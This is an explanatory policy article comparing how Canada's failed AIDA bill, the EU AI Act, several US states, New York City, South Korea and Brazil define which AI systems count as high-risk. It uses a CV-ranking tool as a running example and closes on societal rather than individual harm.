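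Hadfield also proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition might produce better methods than a department would, and officials would have less technical detail to write. But officials would still have to define the results and test the regulators before licensing them. This would probably not have reassured MPs who already thought Parliament was giving away too much power.

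Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, told the meeting on 5 February 2024 that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law or a long delay. He expected disruptive advances at an uncertain date, possibly soon. Perkins replied that he never liked passing an imperfect bill, especially one this important. Nine days later, Perkins suggested to Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, that there was no advantage in being first. Balsillie agreed that there was none "if the legislation is wrong", according to openparliament.ca.

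Bengio noted that enforcement of AIDA would be about two years away, so he did not think passing it quickly would be enough. He asked for some duties to apply as soon as the bill became law, beginning with a requirement for developers of the most capable systems to report to the government. Even if the bill had received royal assent on the day he testified, its main rules would have taken effect in February 2026 at the earliest.

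The amended bill allowed Cabinet to bring different sections into force on different days, and a few sections needed no regulations. One required operators to tell people when they might mistake an AI system for a human. Another made it a crime to release a system recklessly if it then caused serious harm. Cabinet could have brought both into force almost immediately, but the government's published timetable did not include an early start for any part of the Act.

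### How the bill died

The dispute over regulations and other problems slowed the bill. It was introduced on 16 June 2022, and the House debated it at second reading on six days spread over almost six months. Parliament of Canada records show that the House approved it on 24 April 2023 in two votes, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. INDU began its hearings five months later, on 26 September.

At that first hearing, the minister described the changes he was considering but did not supply their wording. Two days later the committee adopted a motion demanding the drafts, and on 3 October the minister sent only an overview. On 17 October the committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AIDA amendments until its hearings on AI began. The AIDA text arrived on 28 November. The missing definition had contributed to a two-month argument over documents.

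The committee had the full text of the amendments for 23 of its 34 meetings on the bill. The last of those meetings was on 26 September 2024, and the committee had still not sent the bill back to the House. This suggests that the lack of a definition was not the only obstacle, because the amendments should otherwise have made more difference.

Privacy was another obstacle because C-27 combined AIDA with two other proposed Acts, a new privacy law for businesses and an Act creating a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. The same lawyer from Clark Wilson spent most of the November testimony on the two privacy Acts, including when a business could use personal information without consent and whether the tribunal should exist. The Privacy Commissioner opposed the tribunal. Committees normally take clauses in order, and AIDA was in clause 39, after both privacy Acts, so a disagreement about the tribunal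 could hold up the rules on AI. Many critics asked the government to split the bill, and some wanted it to rewrite AIDA from the beginning.

The government had also introduced AIDA without first consulting the public or industry, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. It planned to consult broadly after royal assent, including on which systems should count as high-impact. This strengthened the objections to delegation, because MPs had neither a definition nor consultation results that might have helped them know what to expect. The committee ended up doing much of the consulting itself, and had heard 86 witnesses by mid-February 2024, by the count of Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member.

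C-27 lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and any government bill that has not passed. C-27 still had to finish in committee, pass two more stages in the House and go through the Senate, and the law required an election by October. Leaving the details to regulations gave the bill's opponents a clear argument and probably delayed it by some months. Its late start in committee and the pairing of its AI provisions with a disputed privacy law seem at least as important, since both kept it in committee long after the government had supplied a definition.

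## Does a list of high-risk uses settle the matter in the European Union?

A list settles the easy cases. EU legislators adopted a list of high-risk uses, Annex III, as part of the AI Act in 2024. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can see from the annex that it will have duties. Harder cases depend on an exemption that firms apply to themselves and on guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published only in draft. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the duties are also unfinished, which is partly why the duties will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

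### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first involves products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. Diagnostic software often meets both conditions. Canada's amended bill, by contrast, left medical devices out of its health care class.

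*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. The legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" could make too many systems high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a hospital ventilator, for example, software that raises an alarm when a patient's oxygen falls would count, but software that adjusts the display for each nurse probably would not. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

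The second route, Annex III, names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a few specific uses, so a system is not high-risk merely because it belongs to an area. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list of uses as exhaustive.

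This partly answers Gillian Hadfield's objection that a list of domains covers too much. Health care is not one of the eight areas, although the annex lists the sorting of emergency calls, so ordinary hospital booking software would probably not be high-risk. Canada's list would have included it. In education, the annex covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education suits them or detect prohibited behaviour. A grammar checker does none of these unless it also marks the work.

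But the list has gaps because the uses on it are narrow. It covers a chatbot tutor that evaluates its pupils' learning, but probably not one that only explains things, even if a school uses it to replace a teacher, as Hadfield feared.

### One recruitment tool at each step

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and shows the recruiter the five best candidates. The tool learned to do this from past hiring decisions, so it is an AI system. The first route does not apply because the tool is neither a product under EU safety law nor part of one. But Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, such as those that analyse applications or evaluate candidates.

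The company cannot avoid this result by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a tool is for. Its draft classifies an almost identical product as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce had wanted Canada's employment class to exclude hiring tools with a human reviewer.

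The next step is Article 6(3), the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. To use it, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as a finished piece of writing
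- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The CV tool meets none of these conditions. Ranking involves judging each candidate, so it is more than a procedural task. The tool works before the recruiter has assessed anyone, so it cannot meet the second or third condition. It fails the fourth because the Commission does not count a specific evaluation of a case as preparation.

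The last step is to check for profiling, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The CV tool profiles every applicant, so it is high-risk for this reason too.

Most tools that judge applicants would meet none of the four conditions anyway, so the profiling rule matters more for tools that judge other people. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for recruiters who depart from a company's usual hiring patterns. It could be exempt under the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption.

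Small changes to the product can change the answer, as examples from the Commission's draft show.

| What the recruitment tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who makes the decision | Yes |
| Converts applications to another file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories | Probably not |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | No |
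| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself and writes the description | Yes |
| Places a job advertisement according to a website's content, without targeting people | No |

The job-description tool that chooses the qualifications influences who can get the job, though the two tools might look the same to a buyer. A company cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a ranking tool into modules that each seem harmless, because the Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

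### An exemption based on tasks

In the Commission's draft, a system can be exempt under Article 6(3) only if it meets one of the four conditions. A provider cannot argue that its system is harmless for some other reason, even though the article refers to "significant risk", which looks like the kind of threshold that Canadian businesses wanted. A CV ranker that an ice-cream kiosk uses to hire summer staff is therefore as high-risk as one that a bank uses for every vacancy. A system that meets a condition may be exempt even if some risks remain.

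This reading makes the law easier to apply, because a vendor knows whether its software ranks people but may have little idea how much harm the ranking will cause. The drawback is that duties also apply to some trivial systems. This is also only the Commission's reading, and the EU's Court of Justice could give more weight to the words "significant risk".

Even a test based on tasks needs words of degree. Under the draft, a tool counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, and an advertising system that does not profile anyone is still high-risk if it "meaningfully conditions" access to jobs. Suppose a tool highlights the parts of each CV that match the job description but gives no score. A recruiter in a hurry might read only those parts, and it is hard to say whether that is an appreciable influence.

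General chatbots raise a different problem because their providers can choose how to describe their purpose. The European Commission says on its AI Act help site that the intended purpose comes from the information and documentation the provider supplies. If an employer set up a chatbot to rank job applicants, and its provider had never suggested using it for recruitment, the employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the duties that come with that role.

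This is clearer than Canada's amendments were, but it places the duties on an employer that may know little about how the chatbot works. The original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical help, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a good reason to put that in their terms.

### How well can firms classify their own systems?

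A provider can use the exemption without prior approval. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the provider must document why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition the system meets and why, and why it does not involve profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the provider's assessment, but the provider may not learn of a mistake until they do.

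The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form. One was a short summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as exempt. A rejected job applicant who looks up the tool will still see which of the four conditions its provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. The European Parliament and Council justified the change as making the burden more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes the risk is insignificant, and the summary would help an outsider judge whether it is.

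There is some evidence that classification is difficult. In March 2023 the German organisation appliedAI published *AI Act*, a study of AI systems that companies use in functions such as marketing and human resources. The study classified 18% of them as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not place the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The 106 systems came from an existing library of use cases, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The researchers found unclear cases in areas including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

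The 40% figure is weak evidence of how clear the law is now. The researchers worked from the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the four conditions in Article 6(3), and the Commission's examples did not exist. A library of use cases is also not a random sample of what companies use. The study does show that specialists in the subject could not classify two in five of the systems from the texts they had.

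The appliedAI Institute has since studied 628 German AI startups under the Act as passed, using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. Its study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classifies only the highest-risk use of each startup's AI. This is a good way to find out where the burden of the law will fall, but the results are not comparable with the 2023 figures, which counted systems. In both studies, the researchers did the classifying. To test how well self-assessment works, researchers would have to let firms classify their own products and then check the answers.

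### Who can change the list?

The Commission can change Annex III by a delegated act, which resembles a Canadian regulation. Article 7 limits this power. The Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can also change the four exemption conditions by a delegated act.

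These limits are tighter than those in section 36.1 of Canada's amended bill, which set no threshold of risk. The Commission would have to explain why hiring software no longer posed a significant risk before deleting hiring from the list, and a court could review whether the explanation satisfied the Act.

Either the Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

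The Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot amend it, so a member of the Parliament who supports one new use in an act but opposes another has to accept or reject both. Under the EU's treaties, an objection also needs a majority of all the Parliament's members, including those who are absent, or a qualified majority in the Council. Still, Canadian MPs would have had no vote on a change to their schedule.

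This extra control slows some changes. The Commission could add chatbot tutors fairly quickly, because education is already one of the eight areas. It probably could not add a general class for systems that rank social media posts, which Canada's list included, because that class fits none of the eight areas. The Parliament and Council would have to pass an amending law to add it.

### Late guidelines and a new start date

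Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, and CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* described this as its second missed deadline. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reported that the draft appeared on 19 May. The part about Annex III alone is almost 150 pages long, which suggests that the annex leaves much open.

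The European Commission gave firms until 23 July 2026 to comment on its draft guidelines before formal adoption, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help site. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Firms can use the draft to plan, but the Commission may still change the examples they rely on.

A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the duty it covers. The maker of the CV tool would much rather follow a published method for managing risk than invent one and hope that a regulator accepts it. The standards do not determine which systems are high-risk. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request, and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counted one published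 standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards, the lack of guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification guidelines | 2 February 2026 | Draft only |
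| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It gave companies sixteen more months to comply, so those that had put off preparing because they expected a delay were no worse off. The EU had to pass a law to change the date, whereas Canada's cabinet could have set AIDA's dates on its own.

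In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template that some users of Annex III systems will need when they assess effects on fundamental rights, as the law requires, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Comments close in January 2027, and those users will have to follow the final version.

The postponement also increases the number of systems that escape the duties. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a company that sells its CV tool to one employer before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to others after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Systems for private employers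 have no such deadline, so a company could still be ranking applicants in 2035 with a tool that never had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

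## What happened when US states, South Korea and Brazil tried to draw the same line?

Colorado also postponed its law on high-risk AI, then replaced it before it took effect. New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring software since 2023, South Korea's AI law began in January 2026, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill. Legislators in these places mostly chose fields also on the EU's list, such as hiring and education. They differed much more on how far a machine must contribute to a decision before the law applies.

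### Colorado's chain of definitions

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May 2024. Three linked terms set its scope:

- A "high-risk" system was an AI system that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one.
- A "consequential decision" had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received something in one of eight fields, or on its cost or terms. The fields were education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.
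- A "substantial factor" was an AI output that assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering its outcome.

A tool that ranks CVs easily meets this test, because a ranking helps the recruiter and could change who gets the job. But "assists" and "capable of altering" are easy to satisfy. A program that only summarised each CV would probably have met them too, because a careless summary can stop an applicant from getting an interview.

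Legislators tried to narrow the class of high-risk systems by excluding narrow procedural tasks and some kinds of pattern detection, much as the EU did. They also listed eighteen kinds of technology, including calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and certain chatbots, but excluded them only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. These eighteen exclusions had no effect, because a system that neither made such a decision nor was a substantial factor in it was never high-risk.

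The classification brought heavy duties. Developers and deployers (businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact. Most deployers also had to assess each high-risk system every year, warn people before using it on them and let them appeal against a bad result.

### Objections and delays

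Polis signed the bill with reservations. According to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he disliked that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reconsider this before the law took effect. Logan Cerkovnik runs Thumper.ai, a Denver company that planned to offer language models. He wondered whether the company should stop banks from uploading loan applications and employers from uploading résumés, because a customer that got into trouble might otherwise blame it for supplying "a general purpose tool".

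A task force of legislators, business representatives and public interest groups met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 to look for improvements to the law. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputes by how hard they would be to settle. The members thought they could eventually agree on a more specific definition of "consequential decision" and on better exemptions. They firmly disagreed about "substantial factor" and made no recommendation on it. A likely reason is that a small change to that term could add or remove whole categories of software in every field at once, while negotiators can trade the fields listed under "consequential decision" one at a time.

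Colorado's legislature moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department alleged that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. This objection was to the kind of harm the law addressed, so better definitions of the covered systems would not have resolved it.

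The two sides soon asked the court to pause the case. In their joint motion, which StateScoop quotes, Attorney General Philip Weiser promised not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. The replacement came in May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

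### From "high-risk" to "materially influence"

As of December 2026, Colorado's statute is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's challenge could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the category of high-risk systems and instead covers technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. It applies to similar fields as the earlier law, but no longer includes legal services.

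An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor and it affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that under the 2024 law, the output only had to be capable of affecting the outcome. The new test is narrower but harder to apply in advance, because to know whether a ranking affected a hiring decision, an employer has to know whom the recruiter would have chosen without it.

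Most of the exclusions now work. Spell-checkers and calculators are excluded unconditionally. So are tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, which should cover the CV summariser. A chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids such use. Cerkovnik's company could protect itself with such a policy. An employer that configured the chatbot to rank applicants anyway would lose the exclusion and have to comply, much as it would in the EU.

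The law also excludes "routine scheduling" and "classroom personalization", which resemble the hospital scheduler and chatbot tutor that Gillian Hadfield discussed in Canada. But the scheduling exclusion applies only to decisions that do not materially influence someone's access to a service, so part of the old circularity remains. For example, a scheduler that double-booked patients who often miss appointments could materially influence their access to care. Most Colorado hospitals won't have to decide whether it does, because the law largely exempts health care providers regulated by federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers.

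The duties are much lighter than in 2024. Companies no longer have to take reasonable care against discrimination or carry out annual assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, help people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. A company that misjudges its position under the law also risks less, because until 2030 the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

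### Two standards for one phrase

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule, including through presumptions and examples. His department published draft rules in August 2026. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the department left the definition open, proposing two standards for deciding when an output is negligible and asking the public which to adopt.

Under the first standard, an output is negligible only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it can count even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output is negligible if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The task force had divided over the phrase "substantial factor" in 2025, and the second standard used it to define the term that had replaced it. AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders,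 supported the second standard, arguing that the first would make almost every model output in a credit decision count.

The department adopted the second standard in a new draft on 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It also kept a presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* illustrates the August version with a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. Under the October draft, an employer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

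Crenshaw objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accurate tools. The objection has some merit, because a tool and a recruiter that are both good at spotting strong candidates will often agree even when the recruiter ignores the tool. But a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and the employer is the one that can record how its recruiters decide. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter would have done without seeing the list.

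The department held a hearing on the draft on 26 October, about two months before the law was due to start. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the law started and asked for a twelve-month delay. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but Crenshaw thought this was too vague to plan around.

California's test depends more on what the human does. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that regulations under the state's privacy law, which also apply to these decisions from 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The same CV ranker could therefore be exempt in California and covered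 in Colorado. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. According to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), the bill covered consequential decisions in fields including education, employment, health care and legal services. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports that he argued its framework was burdensome, too rigid for a fast-changing industry, and would cost developers nearly $30 million in compliance.

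Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) notes that observers had considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's law. Governor Youngkin vetoed it anyway, and his main reasons would have applied to almost any law that required assessments for a class of AI systems, however carefully legislators had defined the class.

Texas dropped the high-risk class. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, resembled Colorado's 2024 law, with duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Businesses and free-market groups complained about its cost and its effect on innovation, and in March 2025 he introduced a much shorter bill, HB 149. It became law that June and took effect in January 2026. HB 149 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as unlawfully discriminate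 or encourage people to harm themselves. Its first stated purpose is to advance the responsible development and use of AI, and its second is to protect people from foreseeable risks.

Texas's HB 149 does not require a company to work out whether its product is high-risk, but it does little about unintended harm. A disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to show intent under the law. A vendor whose CV ranker unintentionally disfavours women has therefore not broken it, though federal employment law may still apply to the employer.

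### How employers in New York City decided that they were not covered

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools for hiring and promotion. If an employer uses one, an independent auditor must test it for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

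The law applies to a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's narrow definition, the employer must rely solely on the output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight falls outside the law, even if the tool has already hurt candidates' chances. Few employers record these weights, and applicants cannot see them.

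For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave the output too little weight for the law to apply. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases from a violation. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". They also found that almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The audited tools may have been fair, but an employer with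 a bad result had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not apply to it, so the published audits are poor evidence about other employers' tools.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Few complaints were to be expected, because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. The auditors also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases when they reviewed the same companies.

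Those 17 were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. Still, the difference between 1 and 17 is large for two public bodies looking at the same companies. Better enforcement would find more missing audits, but an employer could still argue that it gave the tool too little weight for the law to apply.

### South Korea's list and its decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. "High-impact AI" must meet two conditions. It must be capable of significantly affecting, or endangering, people's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and someone must use it in a listed field. The Act names ten fields:

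- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions such as hiring and loan screening that significantly affect individuals' rights
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public
- the assessment of school pupils

An eleventh item lets the government add other fields by presidential decree. The legislature also left many details of the duties to decree, along with the amount of computing power at which separate safety duties apply to very large models. This resembles Canada's use of regulations, except that Korean legislators put a list of fields in the Act from the beginning.

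The decree took effect on the same day as the Act and added no new fields. Its main help for a company unsure whether its system is high-impact is a confirmation procedure. The company must first assess the system itself, and can then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is high-impact. The ministry considers factors such as the field of use and the severity and frequency of the risks, and normally has 30 days to reply. Canada's amended bill did not give companies the right to ask for such confirmation.

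Under the ministry's guidelines, whether a system qualifies depends heavily on whether a person takes part in the final decision. According to Korean press reports at the time, officials said that self-driving vehicles able to operate without a driver were almost the only existing products likely to qualify. If so, a system that ranks CVs for a recruiter who makes the final decision would probably avoid the main duties, even though hiring is on the list. The list looks about as broad as the EU's, but the guidelines have made the class far smaller.

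A small class suited the government, which wanted the Act to promote the industry as well as regulate it. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing administrative fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Companies have so far had little reason to contest whether their systems belong to the class, so it is too early to know whether the guidelines would hold up in a serious dispute.

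### Brazil's two categories

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, would ban systems of "excessive risk" and regulate high-risk systems. In the Senate's text, the banned systems include autonomous weapons, social scoring by public authorities, and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others. The text would also ban live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for some police work.

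Brazil's bill defines high-risk systems by a list of uses, including critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, essential services, medical diagnosis, the courts and border control. It also lists autonomous vehicles in public spaces, which Canada's seven classes omitted. Shortly before the Senate voted, senators removed the systems that large online platforms use to select and recommend content. Canada's government had included such systems, and the difference had more to do with politics than with any measurement of risk.

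A national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority, could add high-risk uses to the list. It would judge the likelihood and severity of harm by criteria such as the scale of use, the vulnerability of the people affected and how easily they could reverse the damage. These criteria resemble the factors in Canada's companion document, but in Brazil they would guide additions to a list that legislators had already approved. The regulators would have more freedom than the European Commission, which can add uses only within eight existing areas.

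The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025. The committee had not voted by the end of that year. If the deputies amend the bill, it must return to the Senate, so the list could change again before any company has to use it.

### Who decides, when and by what test

| Law | Who decides first | When | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
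| Canada, amended AIDA (never passed) | The firm | Before sale | Is a listed use intended? |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Before sale | Is a listed use intended, and do none of the exemptions apply? |
| New York City | Employer | Before use | Does the output outweigh other factors? |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Deployer | Before use, but the test concerns each decision | Does the output affect the outcome more than negligibly? |
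| South Korea | AI company, which can ask the ministry | Before launch | Is the field listed, and is the effect significant? |
| Brazil (bill) | Developer or deployer, subject to regulators | Before sale or use | Is the use listed? |

The hardest recurring problem is measuring how much a machine contributes to a human decision. New York City, Colorado, California and South Korea all have to do this, and each would treat the same CV ranker differently. The EU mostly avoids the problem by classifying tools by their purpose, but this means it also covers tools that recruiters ignore. In every row of the table, companies classify their own systems. This takes little effort, and no regulator could inspect every product first, but New York's experience shows that outsiders can learn little from self-classification unless companies that claim to be exempt have to say so publicly. The EU's registration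 rule requires them to, but none of the US laws described here has an equivalent.

Colorado and the EU have both had problems with late rules, although South Korea had its decree ready on time. Other difficulties are more local. The equal protection challenge to Colorado's first law depends on the US Constitution, the eighteen empty exclusions were a drafting mistake that the state largely corrected, and New York's misdirected calls were an administrative failure. A city can retrain its helpline staff fairly quickly, but it is much harder to write a test of influence that an employer can apply honestly and a regulator can check.

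## Can a law about harm to individuals cover harm spread across a society?

The laws described so far mainly regulate decisions about particular people, such as who gets a job or a loan. AI can also damage things that people share, including fair elections and stable financial markets. A law based on harm to individuals can cover some of this damage, because a regulator can add up small individual losses, but it works much less well when nobody has a personal loss.

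### Why societal harm is different

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and divides it into individual, collective and societal harm according to whose interest suffers. Suppose a city paid fair compensation to everyone misidentified by its police force's biased facial recognition system, but kept using the system. The payments would make up for the individual harm, and so for the collective harm. But the societal harm would remain, because everyone in the city would still live under a police force that treats people differently by race.

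Courts usually expect claimants to show a loss of their own, and no resident can claim unequal policing of other people as such a loss. This difficulty remains even if, as a sceptic could argue, an interest everyone shares is still an interest of individuals.

Smuha identifies three reasons lawsuits by individuals leave societal harm unchecked. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them (the knowledge gap problem). If they do know, their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem). They may also have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted (the egocentrism problem). For instance, someone who gives an app their data in exchange for a free quiz has little reason to complain if a campaign uses that data to manipulate other voters.

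Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many small acts. Several companies may supply parts of one system, and many organisations may use similar systems, so it can be impossible to say which of them caused the damage. Individual rights sometimes protect against such harm. In 2020 a Dutch court used the right to privacy to stop SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. But someone first had to know about SyRI and be willing to challenge it in court.

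### What witnesses said AIDA left out

In February 2024, Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to extend AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only individuals, to groups and communities. He warned that without this change "we may be leaving out most of what we want to cover". One of his examples was a biased hiring system. An applicant can rarely tell whether she was rejected because of bias, since a fair system would also turn down many good candidates, but an auditor who compares thousands of results can see that the system favours men.

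This problem of proof is serious in a lawsuit but less serious under AIDA, because the bill gave the applicant no right to sue. It separately required firms to reduce the risk of biased output. A firm can measure that risk by comparing groups, without knowing which applicants the bias harmed.

Cofone's other examples are harder to fit into the bill. He mentioned the misrepresentation of minorities, misinformation that polarises voters, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. He described damage to democracy as a harm to a group, but in Smuha's terms it is societal. If Parliament had only added "or a group" to the definition, firms would have looked for physical, psychological or economic damage to groups, but they still would not have had to consider whether an election was fair.

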